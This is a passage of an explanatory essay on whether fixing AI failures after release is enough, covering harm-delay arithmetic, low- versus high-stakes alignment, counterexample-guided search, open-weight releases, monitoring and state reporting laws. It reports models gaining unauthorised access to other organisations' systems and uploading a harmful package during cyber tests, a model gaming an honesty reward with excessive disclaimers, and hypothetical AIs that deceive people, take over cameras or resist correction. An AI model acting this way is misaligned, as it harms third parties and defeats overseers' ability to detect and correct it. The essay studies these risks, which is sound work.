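Asking more people reduces random errors but not shared ones. If nearly everyone overlooks the same statistical mistake, repeating the question produces the same wrong answer. Low sensitivity limits the damage from a few such errors within an argument, but a prover can choose subclaims that all contain the mistake. The theorem would still hold, but the protocol would reward the wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol does not solve.

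## When fixing each failure after release is enough

Overseers who miss a mistake before release may still be able to fix it afterwards. A developer who can patch a system chooses a response after seeing the attack, rather than before. It may then be enough for every failure to have its own fix, which is a for-all-exists claim.

Patching is enough only if four conditions hold:

1. Somebody notices the failure.
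2. A fix exists that keeps the system useful, and it arrives in time.
3. The harm done before the fix is tolerable.
4. The fix does not bring back failures that earlier fixes removed.

Without the word "useful", the second condition would be almost empty, because switching a system off stops most failures.

### What a delay costs

Suppose customers discover that they can talk an online shop's chatbot into refunds the shop doesn't owe them. Let h be the harm per day, D the number of days until the shop notices, and R the number of days it then takes to repair the chatbot. One failure costs

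h × (D + R).

If a failure loses the shop $2,000 a day, and the shop takes 10 days to notice it and 2 more to fix it, the failure costs $24,000. Six such failures a year cost $144,000, and the shop can decide whether the chatbot is worth that. Halving the repair time would save $2,000 per failure, while halving the detection time would save $10,000.

The formula works only if the harm per day stays the same. If the trick spreads online and the losses double every day, starting from $2,000, they total about $8.2 million over the same 12 days and $126,000 over 6 days. If nobody ever notices the failure, the losses continue for as long as the chatbot runs.

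Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. Suppose each day of an unrepaired failure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible loss. A failure that lasts 12 days then carries a chance of about 1.2%. With six such failures a year, the chance of at least one such loss reaches 51% within ten years. Faster detection and repair would lower this risk, but if the first occurrence causes the whole loss, as when the agent in the plant opens the wrong valve, they can only prevent the next one. The formula is wrong in that case, because its predicted harm shrinks to zero as D and R do, even though the tank has burst.

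### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano uses this difference to split the problem of aligning AI systems in two. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The developer can train on the decisions that come up, without anticipating the difficult ones. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

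In the formal version, let L be the most that one decision can cost and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take effect. The product L × k is the possible damage before a correction, much like harm per day times delay. The goal is that over T decisions, the system loses at most a constant times

L × k × √T

compared with an aligned system. Take the constant as 1, and suppose a decision costs at most $10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the limit is $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The average loss shrinks because the system keeps learning from its mistakes.

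Christiano derives this bound for a standard training method only under strong assumptions, including a perfect measure of how good each decision is and a convex loss function. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, and for them Christiano offers only an informal argument that something similar should hold.

The other half of the problem is handling catastrophes. If one decision can destroy most of what people care about, L × k is as large as the total value at stake and the bound guarantees nothing. The developer then needs one system that avoids the catastrophic decision in every situation it will meet, which is an exists-for-all claim.

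A situation can be dangerous overall even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still do great damage there if people could not understand the steps. Patching would fail because nobody would notice what needed fixing. A low-stakes setting also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. An agent that can resist correction may therefore turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one.

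### How repeated repair becomes a search for one design

The fourth condition, that a fix must not undo earlier ones, brings back the stronger quantifier order. Suppose a chocolate maker wants to sell a box that any group of one to six people can share equally. Every group has a suitable box, such as a box of five for five people. The maker starts with one chocolate per box. When a couple complains, the maker switches to two. When three friends complain, the maker switches to three, and the couple complains again. If the maker responds only to the latest complaint, this can go on forever.

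The remedy is to keep a list of complaints and require the next box to satisfy all of them. Computer scientists call this *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, uses it to complete unfinished programs. A programmer leaves gaps in the code, and a computer searches for a way to fill them that meets the specification. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with an empty list and any candidate design.
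2. Look for a case that the candidate fails. If there is none, stop, because the candidate handles every case.
3. Add the failed case to the list.
4. Look for a new candidate that handles every case on the list. If there is none, stop, because no design handles every case.
5. Return to step 2 with the new candidate.

If the box may hold at most 100 chocolates and the maker always tries the smallest suitable one, the search takes five rounds.

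| Round | Group sizes on the list | Candidate box | Smallest group it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60 | none |

The procedure breaks an exists-for-all problem into simpler questions. Step 2 looks for a case where one fixed design fails, and step 4 looks for a design that handles a fixed list of cases, which can be much shorter than the set of all cases. In this example, groups of six never had to complain, because any box that suits groups of two and three also suits groups of six.

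With finitely many cases, the search always ends, because each round adds a new case to the list, but it may end in failure. If the box could hold at most 50 chocolates, the maker would find in round 5 that no single box suits groups of two, three, four and five. The search also ends if there are finitely many possible designs, because each counterexample rules out at least the current design.

If groups and boxes can be any size, the search never ends. Every finite list of groups has a suitable box, but a box of n chocolates never works for a group of n + 1. A developer in this position could fix every reported failure, keep all the earlier fixes and still never have a system that handles every case.

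Even a search that must end can take far too long if each counterexample rules out very little. MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* gives an example in which a program should add 10 to a number, double the result and add 1. A wrong candidate doubles first, then adds 10, then adds 1. For the input 0, the right answer is 21, but the candidate produces 11. If the recorded counterexample also includes the candidate's intermediate results, 0 and 10, it doesn't rule out a program that doubles, adds 1 and then adds 10. That program is equally wrong, but its intermediate results are 0 and 1. Similarly, a patch that blocks only the exact wording of a harmful prompt rules out very little.

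Step 2 is also harder for AI developers than for the chocolate maker, who can check all six groups. Chatbot testers can miss a universal jailbreak. When they stop finding failures, the developer has a candidate that handles the list, but the search may not be over.

Step 4 requires retesting because further training can change a neural network's behaviour in unintended ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training reward meant to encourage honesty, which the model learned to earn by adding excessive disclaimers. Partly for this reason, Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks. It later paused changes to all such tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of them as faulty, and required each repaired task to pass a new review before reuse.

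### Searching with imagined failures

In a high-stakes setting, the first real counterexample may be a disaster. Christiano's *My research methodology* describes a similar search carried out on paper. He alternates between proposing a method for training AI systems and looking for a counterexample, which is a plausible story in which the method produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He aims to find one method that works in every plausible world.

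| Proposed method | Story of how it fails |
|---|---|
| An AI predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos | The AI finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people a pleasant fiction |
| AI assistants help people spot a plan's hidden consequences, for instance through debate | The AI's knowledge of the world is too complex to split into parts that assistants can check |
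| The AI's model of the world must be one that people can understand and use to predict the videos | The model describes only atoms, and the search for it has no reason to add the facts people care about |

The first version of the third story turned out to be impossible, because a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that contains that computer. Christiano then found a version without this flaw, in which the AI uses a simpler model that is still unfamiliar to people, and went back to improving the method.

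A failure that has already happened is clearly possible, but an imagined one must also be checked for plausibility. If the standard for "plausible" is too loose, the search discards good methods, and if it is too strict, the search may keep a method that fails in a scenario wrongly dismissed as implausible.

The search succeeds if it produces a precise method for which nobody can find a failure story. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of this at 25–50%. The search can also end with a general explanation of why every method might fail, which Christiano would also consider useful. Success would not prove the method safe. Christiano expected, at best, convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a problem, so the result would depend on how good people are at imagining failures.

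### Models that stay on the developer's computers

Patching works best for a *hosted* model, which runs on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor requests, block an account, and change a filter for all users at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including scams and cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that in each case it stopped the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

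Somebody noticed the failure in each of these cases, so they are weak evidence of how much misuse goes unnoticed. A patch also cannot take back an answer already given. This hardly matters for spam, because the harm depends on sending messages day after day, but if the answer contains instructions that a person could use to build a weapon, the damage may be done once it is sent.

### Models that nobody can recall

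A developer who publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone run a copy. The developer can release a better version later, but users don't have to install it, and an attacker has good reason not to. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. The developer therefore has to make a fix before publication if it is to reach every copy.

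The Chinese company Moonshot AI used that chance in October 2026. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it had found that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws, partly because of security material in its general training data. According to Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot removed such material from two stages of training and kept ordinary programming tasks. In Moonshot's own test, the released version exploited 81% of a set of real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

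The cuts therefore removed only about a tenth of the model's successes, and the released model is still far more capable of attacks than its predecessor. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, perhaps on the kind of material Moonshot left out. Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro doesn't extend what the most capable attackers can do, because it remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This argument is about how much harm the release adds, so it could be true even if the model is dangerous. It is weaker for attackers whom the closed models' safeguards would have stopped.

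Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4. The gap gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still fix them. For the earlier Kimi K3, the planned gap was 11 days, and British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before it ended. But some failures take months to find, and these gaps last only a week or two.

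After an open model is published, other people have to do the patching. If an attacker uses the model to find a flaw in a company's software, the company may be able to repair it. Moonshot points out that defenders can also use the model to look for flaws. Each flaw may have a fix, but thousands of organisations then have to install it before attackers reach them.

### Agents that act on real systems

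An agent can do harm within minutes, before anyone has read what it did. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) took place in April. On July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic began a review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Detection had taken 12 to 16 weeks and the first countermeasure less than a day, so a faster repair would have made almost no difference. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic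 found a fourth incident, from January, only in August because its first search had missed some of the records.

Even a quick response can come too late. In one incident, a model uploaded a harmful software package to a public library. The library's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then the package had run on 15 systems.

Anthropic has since added monitors that check an agent's action before it takes effect. These monitors can respond to the particular action the agent has chosen, but before it causes harm. In tests, they reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Both kinds of monitor therefore depend on detecting the failure, and the first must detect it before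 the action takes effect.

The company has also added the incidents to its tests for new models, much as step 3 adds a failure to the list. It acknowledges that its earlier tests did not anticipate them and that other gaps probably remain. The newer models also don't yet handle every failure on the list. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. A strict version of step 4 would reject both newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models correctly stated that they were in a simulation. It also expects the safeguards on its released products to add protection that the test setup lacked.

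### Deadlines that start after discovery

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both set duties before release and deadlines for reporting failures for developers of the largest AI models. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of establishing it or having good reason to believe it happened |
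| Report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk |
| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model, with summaries of risk assessments if the developer is large | The same |
| Test result that the state requires for release | None | None |

The reporting deadlines fit the for-all-exists order, in which a failure happens and somebody responds. But they limit only the time between the developer learning of an incident and reporting it. Neither law sets a deadline for discovering an incident or repairing its cause. If an incident took 12 to 16 weeks to discover, as Anthropic's earliest one of the spring did, the authorities would hear of it after about 14 to 18 weeks under California's deadline, and 12 days sooner under New York's.

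Most incidents that developers must report have already caused harm. Both laws list death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, and harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe, even if no harm has occurred. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not have counted, because the company reported no injuries, no damage on that scale and no attempts by the models to hide what they had done.

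Before release, the laws require disclosure more than safety. A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some level of risk, the law makes that promise enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws don't require the developer to claim that one set of safeguards handles every threat.

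An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before launch, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 contains neither requirement.

Both laws also exclude giving a model to outside testers from their definitions of release, so the report on a new model is not yet due during tests like those in which Anthropic's incidents happened. But large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

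After an incident with an open-weight model, a report can warn potential victims and help them protect their systems, but neither the state nor the developer can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A legal duty can prevent such a model from spreading only if it applies before the weights are released, and at that stage both laws mainly require the developer to publish documents.
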